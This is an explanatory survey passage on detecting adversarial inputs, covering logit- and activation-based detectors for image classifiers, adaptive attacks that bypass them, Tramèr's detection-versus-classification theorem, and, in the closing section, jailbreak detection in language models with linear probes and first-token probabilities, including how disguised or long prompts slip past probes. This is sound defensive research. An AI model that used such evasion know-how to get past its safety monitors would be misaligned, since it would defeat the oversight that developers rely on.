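Across six networks and six collections of unfamiliar pictures, ATLI lowered the average false-positive rate from 54.5% with the maximum logit to 47.8%, and raised the average AUC from 81.9% to 86.9%. Shijo and colleagues count familiar pictures as the positives, so their false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In attack detection, this would be called the miss rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

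Using ranks 10 to 80 for every network, instead of adapting them to each one, achieved almost two thirds of the improvement, with a miss rate of 50.2%. Shijo and colleagues chose that range after seeing which ranks worked on real unfamiliar pictures, so 50.2% may understate the simpler method's miss rate. ATLI also needs little data, as its miss rate was 48.1% with 1,000 training pictures instead of 100,000.

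A miss rate near 50% is still high, but not unusual for scores based on logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports average miss rates above 60% for softmax, maximum-logit and energy scores across many networks.

Shijo and colleagues tested ATLI only on out-of-distribution pictures, not on attacks. It might help detect attacks, because most attacks concentrate on the top few classes and may leave the logits in the middle ranks unusual. But ATLI's artificial inputs are blends and unusual activations, and the ranks that best separate those aren't necessarily the ones an attack disturbs.

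### Introspection-Net

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained a small network to find the useful patterns instead of choosing a formula. Introspection-Net takes all the logits of a trained classifier and predicts whether the classifier's answer is right (1) or wrong (0). It has three layers of 128 neurons. As with DLA, the classifier stays unchanged, but Introspection-Net receives only ten logits per picture on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

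The training data consisted of 5,000 ordinary pictures and 700 examples of each of eight kinds of problem:

- pictures that the classifier got wrong after the researchers had covered a small square in black;
- two kinds of random noise and pictures from two other datasets;
- successful FGSM, BIM and DeepFool attacks.

They used the black squares because the MNIST classifier made only 35 natural mistakes on 10,000 test pictures (99.65% accuracy). The table compares AUCs with those of the maximum softmax probability and the Trust Score, which uses distances to the nearest training examples.

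| Input | MNIST: softmax | MNIST: Trust Score | MNIST: Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: Trust Score | CIFAR-10: Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from black squares | 86.3% | 86.5% | 87.8% | 67.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| BIM | 76.0% | 89.9% | 95.8% | 14.4% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| FGSM | 85.6% | 88.6% | 97.9% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| DeepFool | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 95.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
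| Gaussian noise | 24.1% | 82.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Pictures of clothing | 93.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% | 92.4% | 90.7% | 99.1% |

The biggest improvement is on BIM with CIFAR-10, where the softmax score did far worse than guessing but the logits still contained enough information to recognise nearly all of the attacks.

DeepFool on CIFAR-10 is the exception. Its images had an average maximum softmax probability of only 54%, so a simple check for low confidence worked better than the trained network, Introspection-Net. Introspection-Net has all the logits and could in principle calculate the softmax probabilities itself, so its weaker result suggests a problem with training rather than missing information. The 700 DeepFool examples may have been too few.

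The AUCs also don't reflect the many misses at a strict threshold. When Introspection-Net accepted 95% of correct answers on CIFAR-10, it missed 7% of BIM attacks, 56% of FGSM attacks and 72% of DeepFool attacks. The softmax score missed 51% of the DeepFool attacks. Introspection-Net missed 75% of errors caused by black squares, and the other two methods missed slightly more.

The comparison favours Introspection-Net, because it had trained on examples of every kind of problem in the test, while the softmax score and the Trust Score had seen none. Aigrain and Detyniecki call the need for adversarial training examples one of the method's main drawbacks, and propose learning from the logits of ordinary pictures alone as future work. They didn't test whether the network could recognise an attack left out of its training. DLA did poorly on CW after training on other attacks, which is a reason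 to doubt that Introspection-Net would always recognise a new one.

### Adding noise and measuring the shift

A single set of logits shows how far the network's top class is ahead of the others, but not how stable that lead is. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measure stability by adding random noise to the picture and recording how the logits change. They expected noise to shift an adversarial picture's logits towards the true class, while a clean picture's logits would show no such consistent shift.

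Let y be the class that the network predicts and k a rival class. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the gap z_k − z_y. It is negative, because the predicted class has the highest logit.
2. Add random noise to the picture, calculate the gap again, and subtract the original gap. The result is the shift. A positive shift means that the rival has gained on the predicted class.
3. Standardise the shift by subtracting the mean shift for clean pictures of class y and dividing by the standard deviation, both for the same rival k.
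4. Average the standardised shift over many random draws of noise.
5. Flag the picture if the average for any rival reaches the threshold for that pair of classes.

Suppose an attacker has altered a cat picture so that the network's logits are 9 for truck, 6 for cat and 2 for dog. Averaged over noisy copies of the picture, the logits are 7 for truck, 6.5 for cat and 2.2 for dog. Cat's logit minus truck's has moved from −3 to −0.5, a shift of 2.5, and dog's logit minus truck's has moved from −7 to −4.8, a shift of 2.2. The two shifts are similar mostly because the truck logit fell by 2, which adds 2 to the shift for every other class.

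Standardising separates the two shifts. If noise normally shifts clean trucks towards cat by 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the cat shift becomes (2.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 4.2. If the normal shift towards dog is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the dog shift becomes 2.0. If the threshold is 3 for both pairs, the detector flags the picture because of the shift towards cat.

The same calculation also suggests the correct class. The simplest rule replaces the predicted class with the rival whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most, which is "cat" in this example. Roth and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier for each predicted class on the standardised shifts to all the rivals. Training these classifiers required examples of PGD attacks.

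### Why the true class gains

Roth and colleagues argue that common attacks tailor their changes too closely to one exact image. Training makes a network's answers to ordinary images fairly stable under small amounts of noise. A standard attack does nothing to make its wrong answer equally stable, so noise partly undoes the attack.

This effect has to come from the network's nonlinear parts. In a linear network, random noise would raise the gap as often as lower it, and the average shift would be zero for both clean and altered pictures. In a real network, noise also turns some ReLU neurons on or off, which can disrupt the combination of active neurons that the attack relied on.

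That explains why noise should weaken the wrong class, but not why it should strengthen the true class in particular. Roth and colleagues suggest that the true class gains because the altered picture is still close to its original. With changes of up to 8/255, an altered CIFAR-10 picture was on average only 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other picture in the dataset, so most of its surroundings should still belong to the original class. When they averaged the network's predictions over random directions around altered pictures, they found the wrong answer in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class.

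They also ruled out the simpler explanation that altered pictures lie closer to a decision boundary. The average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for altered pictures and 0.27 for clean ones.

Adding noise raised the true class's probability faster than that of any other rival class, but usually not enough to make it the highest. The detector therefore has to measure the direction of the shift, not just check whether the prediction changes.

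### Results of the noise test

The main tests used PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. They could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
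| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

These are among the best results of any detector discussed so far. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the Wide ResNet detector would raise about 20 false alarms per attack caught.

The correction worked nearly as well. Together, the detector and correction raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy on attacked pictures from 2.6% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. Roth and colleagues compare this with a Wide ResNet trained on adversarial inputs, which classified 87.3% of clean pictures and 55.2% of attacked ones correctly. The comparison is uneven because the attack on the adversarially trained network targeted the whole defence, while the attack on the other network did not account for the noise test.

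On the seven-layer network, the test also caught 96.1% of PGD attacks under an L2 limit, with 1.0% false alarms. CW attacks were again harder, as the test caught 91.6% of them with 4.8% false alarms, and the correction raised accuracy on the attacked pictures to only 77.9%.

Roth and colleagues describe the detection test as independent of any attack, but only the means and standard deviations are. Like Rossolini and colleagues, they used both clean and adversarial pictures to set the thresholds, choosing those that gave the highest detection rate for a given limit on false alarms.

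They also tried an attacker who knows about the noise and looks for changes that still work when it is present. Detection on the Wide ResNet fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) then showed that an altered picture can fool the network without producing the shift towards the true class.

### The cost of many noisy copies

The noise test takes far more computation than a score from existing logits. Roth and colleagues used several kinds and strengths of noise, made 256 noisy copies of the picture for each, and took a majority vote. Even one kind and strength requires 257 runs of the network for every input, although a graphics processor can handle many copies at once. They report that the test ran about ten times faster with only the best kind of noise and fewer copies, without a large drop in performance.

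The number of pairs of predicted class and rival also grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes have 90 pairs, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have 999,000. Each pair needs a mean, a standard deviation and a threshold.

The test is much simpler with two classes because there is only one rival class. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) apply the idea to networks that distinguish healthy from diseased chest X-rays, brain scans and retina photographs. They add noise eight times and take the median change in the network's output. The detector flags an image if this median exceeds two standard deviations of the changes for clean images.

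Over three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks, this method caught 94.8% of the attacks on average, with 3.0% false alarms. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retina photographs. These figures cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The researchers acknowledge that doubtful images are more sensitive to noise, so such images could cause more false alarms in a hospital. Even at the published rates, if one image in 10,000 were an attack, there would be about 320 false alarms for each attack caught.

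The best noise strength also depended on the attack. A standard deviation of 0.03 worked best overall, but 0.01 was best for DeepFool, which makes smaller changes. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has to compromise on the noise level. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska expect the method to be weaker against patches, because slight noise hardly affects a large visible change. They leave networks with more than two classes to future work. They also argue that an attack that withstands noise would be difficult to make, but they didn't test one, and the results from 2019 suggest otherwise.

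*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes a detector that tests an answer's stability by covering parts of the picture instead of adding noise. It measures how uncertain the classification becomes and flags the picture if that uncertainty is above a set threshold, because adversarial pictures consistently gave higher uncertainty than clean ones. Unlike the test of Roth and colleagues, it doesn't measure which class gains, so by itself it doesn't recover the true class.

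## Detectors tested by attacks aimed at them

Roth and colleagues' noise test caught far fewer attacks once the attacker took the noise into account. Similarly, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined by designing attacks against each one. In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four common detectors and one of their own this way, so the results are directly comparable.

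The experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and STL-10, with results averaged over three random seeds. Each attack aimed to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class and the detector under test give a low anomaly score. The attacker knew both networks completely and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Each evaluation used 1,000 attacks that had fooled the classifier, 100 for each target class. The detection thresholds were set on clean pictures, with a target false-positive rate of 5%.

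One detector uses the maximum softmax probability, and another uses the energy score. A third is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. The fourth uses the Mahalanobis distance.

### Distance to the nearest class centre

The Mahalanobis detector comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018). They calculate the average activations μ_c for each class c, and one matrix Σ that records how the neurons vary around these averages, alone and in pairs. The squared distance of a new input from class c is

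d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the list of the input's activations. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class. I-defender also models each class with bell curves, but it uses several per class, each with its own shape, while this detector uses one per class and the same shape for all.

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical argument for assuming that the activations of every class follow bell curves of the same shape. If they did, the best way to calculate class probabilities from the activations would have the same form as an ordinary softmax layer. The argument doesn't prove that real activations follow such curves, but assigning pictures to the nearest class centre was about as accurate as using softmax.

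The full detector combines the distances from several layers, using weights learned from examples of attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, it had AUCs of 99.9% against FGSM, 99.6% against BIM, 95.8% against CW and 91.6% against DeepFool, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a simpler "diagonal" version, which ignores how neurons vary together. In the earlier example of two correlated neurons, the full squared distance was 20 for the unusual combination of 3.5 and 1.5 and about 1 for the ordinary combination of 3.5 and 3.5, while the diagonal version gives 2 for both. The 2026 result therefore doesn't measure how well the full detector would do, but there is little reason to expect the full detector to withstand such an attack, since an attacker can follow the gradient of the full distance just as easily.

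### Attacks that look more normal than real pictures

| Detector | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-10: bypass rate | SVHN: bypass rate | STL-10: bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based classifier | 3.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, diagonal | 0.6% | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 2.7% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
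| Verifier | 79.1% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

Flagging 5% of inputs at random would give a bypass rate of 95%. The first four detectors had higher bypass rates than that on all three datasets.

The AUCs on CIFAR-10 are close to zero. If we pair a random attacked picture with a random clean one, the attacked picture has the larger Mahalanobis distance only about once in 180 pairs. A real truck has its own colour and angle, so its activations lie some way from those of the average truck. The attack pulls activations towards a class centre, and nothing in the attack keeps them at an ordinary distance, so they can end up closer to the centre than those of nearly any real truck.

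Reversing the rule to flag inputs that look too typical would catch these particular attacks, but the next attacker could stop once the score looks ordinary. An AUC near zero is bad because it shows how much control the attacker has over the score.

Adversarial pictures can score as more normal than clean ones even when the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that measures how close an input's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training pictures of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of the adversarial pictures from such an attack as more normal than their originals.

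The range monitor of Rossolini and colleagues did much better in its own adaptive test, but it probably faced a much weaker attack.

### A second classifier that checks the first

The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far is a second image classifier. It receives the same picture as the first and calculates its own class probabilities. The anomaly score is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the first classifier chose)

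If the first classifier outputs "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. The score uses more information than a check of whether the two networks agree, because the verifier may also output "truck" but with unusually low confidence.

The verifier starts as an exact copy of the first classifier. During training, a search generates altered pictures that the first classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class and that the verifier also fails to recognise. The verifier then learns to give these pictures their original labels. The search always targets the current verifier, so it can expose new weaknesses as the verifier improves. The verifier also trains on clean pictures, learning to match the first classifier's probabilities.

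This is essentially the established defence of training a network on adversarial inputs, applied to a second network. As usual, this training lowers accuracy. On the same clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the verifier was right 85.7% of the time and the first classifier 93.4%. But the first classifier still provides the answers, so the user loses accuracy only through false alarms. In use, the verifier needs only the picture and the predicted class, not the first network's activations or logits, so the most successful detector in the comparison isn't an activation monitor.

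The detector caught about 43% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 (a bypass rate of 57.2%) and raised false alarms on 5.5% of clean inputs. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each attack it caught.

An attacker could probably bypass the verifier more than 57.2% of the time. The test chose the wrong class in advance, but an attacker who needs only some wrong answer could try all nine wrong classes and keep any that gets past the verifier. Two other attacks under the same limit had similar bypass rates of 57.5% and 57.1%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the three tests are not fully independent, because one of these attacks took candidates from AutoAttack and refined them with PGD against the same verifier.

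### What the activation signatures contributed

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also recorded an "activation signature" for each class, the typical values of its most distinctive activations. When they searched for difficult pictures during training, they gave a small weight to matching the wrong class's signature, so that the pictures' activations in the first network would look normal. They discarded the signatures after training.

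The signatures made detection slightly worse. Without them, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, and the bypass rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. Both measures also improved on SVHN. However, the signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean pictures, clearly on CIFAR-10 and slightly on SVHN. This may be because a search that also has to match a signature finds pictures that are easier for the verifier, and training on easier pictures would produce a more accurate but less robust network.

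Training against attacks aimed at the verifier made far more difference. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training lowered the verifier's AUC from 81.7% to 1.0% and raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%, making it as ineffective as the other four detectors.

This also means the main comparison was uneven, because only the verifier had trained against attacks aimed at it. The results are strong evidence against fixed scores, but they don't rule out activation-based detectors trained the same way. GraphRectify, by the same two researchers, reads activations and had a higher average AUC in its own adaptive tests, though the attacks in those tests may have been weaker.

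### A different limit on the changes

The verifier trained only on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. A CW attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 had a bypass rate of 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, about what it would have if the verifier flagged 5% of inputs at random. On STL-10 the bypass rate was 37.6%, lower than the 51.3% under the usual limit.

Image size may explain this difference. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changes within 8/255 per value add up to an L2 distance of at most 1.7, so the L2 attack could make much larger overall changes than any the verifier had trained on. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels and have nine times as many values, which raises that maximum to 5.2. If the experiment kept that size, as the longer running time suggests, an L2 distance of 3.0 was well within the range of overall changes the verifier had trained on.

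So the size of the changes may have contributed as much to the failure on CIFAR-10 as the way the attack distributed them. A test at an L2 distance of 1.7 or less would help separate the two effects. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within either limit, as long as the picture still serves the attacker's purpose.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

The detector that held up best was a network trained to classify attacked pictures correctly. This makes sense because Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, although a very slow one.

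The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that answers with a class or rejects the input. The system is robust on a picture at distance ε if it classifies the unaltered picture correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. If a system is robust on 80% of pictures at distance ε, we can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust on at least 80% of pictures at distance ε/2.

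The new classifier works as follows:

1. Give the picture to the original system. If the system accepts it, use its answer.
2. If the system rejects it, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and use the answer for that picture. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker alters a cat picture x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂, and the system rejects x̂. The search must find something, because the original cat is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. It might find some other picture x′ instead. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from the cat, so

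d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust on the cat up to distance ε, so it classifies every picture it accepts within that distance as a cat. The answer is therefore "cat" whether the system accepts x̂ in the first step or classifies whichever picture the search finds.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose we send 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearest valid message. In general, a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

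The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. Even a small picture has far too many neighbours within ε/2 to check them all, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find one that a neural network accepts. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this matters because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on 100% of their training pictures and still do much worse on new ones.

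The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified picture within ε/2. Detection is therefore easier than classification in the sense that, with unlimited computing time, it can achieve the same level of robustness against changes twice as large.

### Checking a detector's claims

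The theorem lets us compare a detector's results with those of the best robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. The first step is to estimate the share of pictures on which the whole system is robust:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-positive rate − miss rate − the classifier's error rate on clean pictures

One detector that Tramèr examined had a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% on CIFAR-10, against attacks with an L2 limit of 4.0. The classifier's error rate was 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives 56%, so the detector would imply a classifier that is robust on 56% of pictures at a distance of 2.0. The best known classifier was robust on 10% at that distance. Either the detector's developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their attack was too weak, even though it targeted the detector.

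Tramèr checked 14 detectors this way, and 12 implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for three detectors described above.

| Detector | Limit on changes | Robust accuracy implied by the results | Best known classifier at half that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance, full version | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
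| Noise test | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Calling these percentages "claims" is a little harsh, because many of the papers tested only fixed attacks, while Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Ma and colleagues, for instance, themselves reported that an attack on NIC could succeed 97% of the time. But a reader who takes a detection rate of 96% as a measure of security also assumes that it holds in the worst case, and the calculation shows how implausible that is.

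A detector can pass this check and still be evaded. Hosseini and colleagues evaded the noise test, even though its 66% is plausible. The noise test's main results were 99.1% detection, 0.2% false alarms and 96.2% accuracy, for which the formula gives an implausible 95%. The 66% probably reflects the test in which the attacker knew about the noise.

For the verifier on CIFAR-10, subtracting 5.5% false alarms, 57.2% misses and 7.0% classifier errors leaves a robust accuracy of about 30%. The best classifier in the table reaches 79% at half the limit, so the verifier's result is not suspicious. The gap also suggests a lot of room for improvement, because by the reverse theorem that classifier would give a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, given unlimited computing time.

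Certified defences provide some independent support for the factor of two. They come with a proof that no change within the limit can succeed, so a weak attack can't inflate their results. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector had about the same robust accuracy as a certified classifier tested at half the limit: 37% at 8/255 compared with 39% at 4/255, and 32% at 16/255 compared with 33% at 8/255.

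### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification is presumably possible, and robust detection may be too. A fast detector might also be easier to build than a fast classifier, because the theorem guarantees only a slow classifier.

The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches. Its proof adds two distances together, but patches are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which doesn't behave like a distance. For example, two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one slightly larger patch.

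The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change once the attack begins. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a defender who can also train on the incoming pictures, altered or not, without knowing their labels. Combining this training with the option to reject inputs gave a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. The defender has to train further after the inputs arrive, which would be awkward for a system that has to answer immediately.

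*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) provides theoretical support for such defences. It constructs tasks with many valid answers in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed, published model that uses a similar amount of computation. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on these specially built tasks, so it shows that the advantage can exist but not how large it would be for images.

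### How much do real attackers know?

All these results concern an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector. Defenders can reply that such attackers are rare. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics and that security teams therefore give adversarial defences a low priority.

In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also looked at a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, in which the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge. On that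 view, high detection rates against standard attacks have some practical value.

Access also seems to be limited in practice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders usually can't query systems that detect network intrusions and can't freely change their inputs.

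The evidence that attackers don't use gradients is weaker than the evidence that they often lack access. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a successful adversarial input may look like an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove their claim.

An attacker without access to the detector can also build a substitute. Carlini and Wagner tested this on a detector that reads the activations of convolutional layers. They trained one copy for the attacker and one for the defender, each on a different half of the training data, and assumed that the attacker knew the classifier. Inputs designed to evade the attacker's copy also evaded the defender's 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes. Secrecy protected I-defender better, but in that test the attacker had to copy the classifier as well as the detector.

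The 4.1% may understate how easy it is to copy a classifier. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker can start from nearly the same network. An attacker without any model can try random changes and keep the ones that work best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. This takes many queries, so limiting them would help, but 15.5% of the survey's participants allowed unlimited queries.

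*VectorSmuggle* (2026) studies data hidden in the databases that AI systems search. It therefore advises against relying on an attacker's lack of access if the protection has to last. That seems right for a system that many people can query, or one built on a public model. In the survey, 36.5% of participants reported that their models accept no outside queries. A company in that position has better reason to accept a detector that takes little compute but stops only standard attacks.

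## Adversarial prompts to language models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Jailbreaks are similar to images altered to fool a classifier, but detectors designed for image classifiers are hard to adapt to language models.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of activations, and the last layer produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A prompt of 500 tokens gives 500 lists of activations per layer, which the detector has to combine into a single classification of the prompt.

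A language model's logits stand for possible next words, so there is no predicted class whose normal ranges a detector could look up. The attacker can also write any text, with no limit like 8/255. The training text is so varied that ranges wide enough to cover it would accept nearly everything, while on-off patterns would often be new even for harmless prompts. As *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* points out, the training text also contains dangerous material, so a harmful prompt may resemble it.

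### Looking for anomalies anyway

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026, *What Intermediate Layers Know*) looked for a way to detect harmful prompts without training a classifier. They applied the model's final weights to the activations of earlier layers to get a rough next-token prediction at each depth. They then calculated the entropy of that prediction for every token and measured how often the entropy fell from one token to the next.

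About two thirds of the way through the network, this measure separated harmful from harmless prompts with an average AUC of 94% on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On Gemma-7B, the AUC was 76%, and entropy tended to rise for harmful prompts instead of falling. The method therefore needs some harmful examples to establish whether a rise or a fall in entropy signals a harmful prompt.

The measure failed when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, and the AUC fell to 35% on Llama and Qwen, worse than guessing. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it responds to how a prompt is built rather than whether the prompt is harmful. They leave a comparison with simple features such as prompt length to future work, so the 94% may partly reflect differences in such features between the collections.

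Standard anomaly detectors can also work on language models, but they may not work with harmless data alone. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares three of them, including the one-class support vector machine that NIC uses, using reference data that include both harmless and malicious prompts.

### What a linear probe does

Developers more often train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations. For a token with activations h₁ to h_n, the probe calculates

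z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_n h_n + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The developer collects exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, runs the language model on them, and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. The language model itself doesn't change.

Suppose two activations have weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 3 and 1 give z = 4 and a probability of 98%. Activations of 0.5 and 1 give z = −1 and a probability of 27%.

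A probe needs examples of harm, unlike an anomaly detector, and like DLA it may miss kinds of harm that the examples don't cover. But it can flag a dangerous request written in ordinary English, and it can learn to accept a gardening question in a rare dialect, even though an anomaly detector might flag that question.

Probes are popular mainly because they require almost no extra computation. The language model has already computed the activations, so a probe only adds a weighted sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

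### One harmful sentence in a million tokens

A probe gives one score per token, and the result depends heavily on how the developer combines these scores. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 6 and the rest score −2. The average over the whole prompt is −1.92, which looks harmless, but the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens is 6.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) ran into this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they asked to judge the same prompts.

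| Detector | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Very long ordinary prompts flagged | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 1.0% |
| Improved probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

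Taking the highest moving average finds the harmful passage, but in a very long prompt, some harmless passage is more likely to score high by chance. The improved probe passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It matches the large model fairly well with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

On harder cases, the improved probe still flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks and missed 42% of harmful requests that another Gemini model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

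### Reading the first few words of the answer

Some detectors use the logits instead. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* records the negative log probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer, then classifies these 250 numbers with a support vector machine trained on successful attacks and harmless prompts. The idea is that when a model answers an ordinary prompt, one or two first words are usually much more likely than the rest, while a jailbreak leaves more candidates.

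On Llama 2, the detector caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged one of 2,400 harmless prompts. On Vicuna, another open model, it caught 93.7% and flagged about 12%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise roughly four false alarms for each attack it caught on Llama 2 and over 1,200 on Vicuna. OpenAI showed outsiders only the five highest token probabilities for GPT-4. Using those, the detector caught 85% of 40 attacks and flagged 9.5% of harmless prompts. All these models are now several generations old, and the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna suggests that a developer would have to test the method on each new model.

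*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as a possible jailbreak when the model's most likely first token has a low probability. By itself, this measure works on some models and fails badly on others. For one attack on the larger version of Vicuna, the AUC was 4.7%, because this probability was usually higher for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

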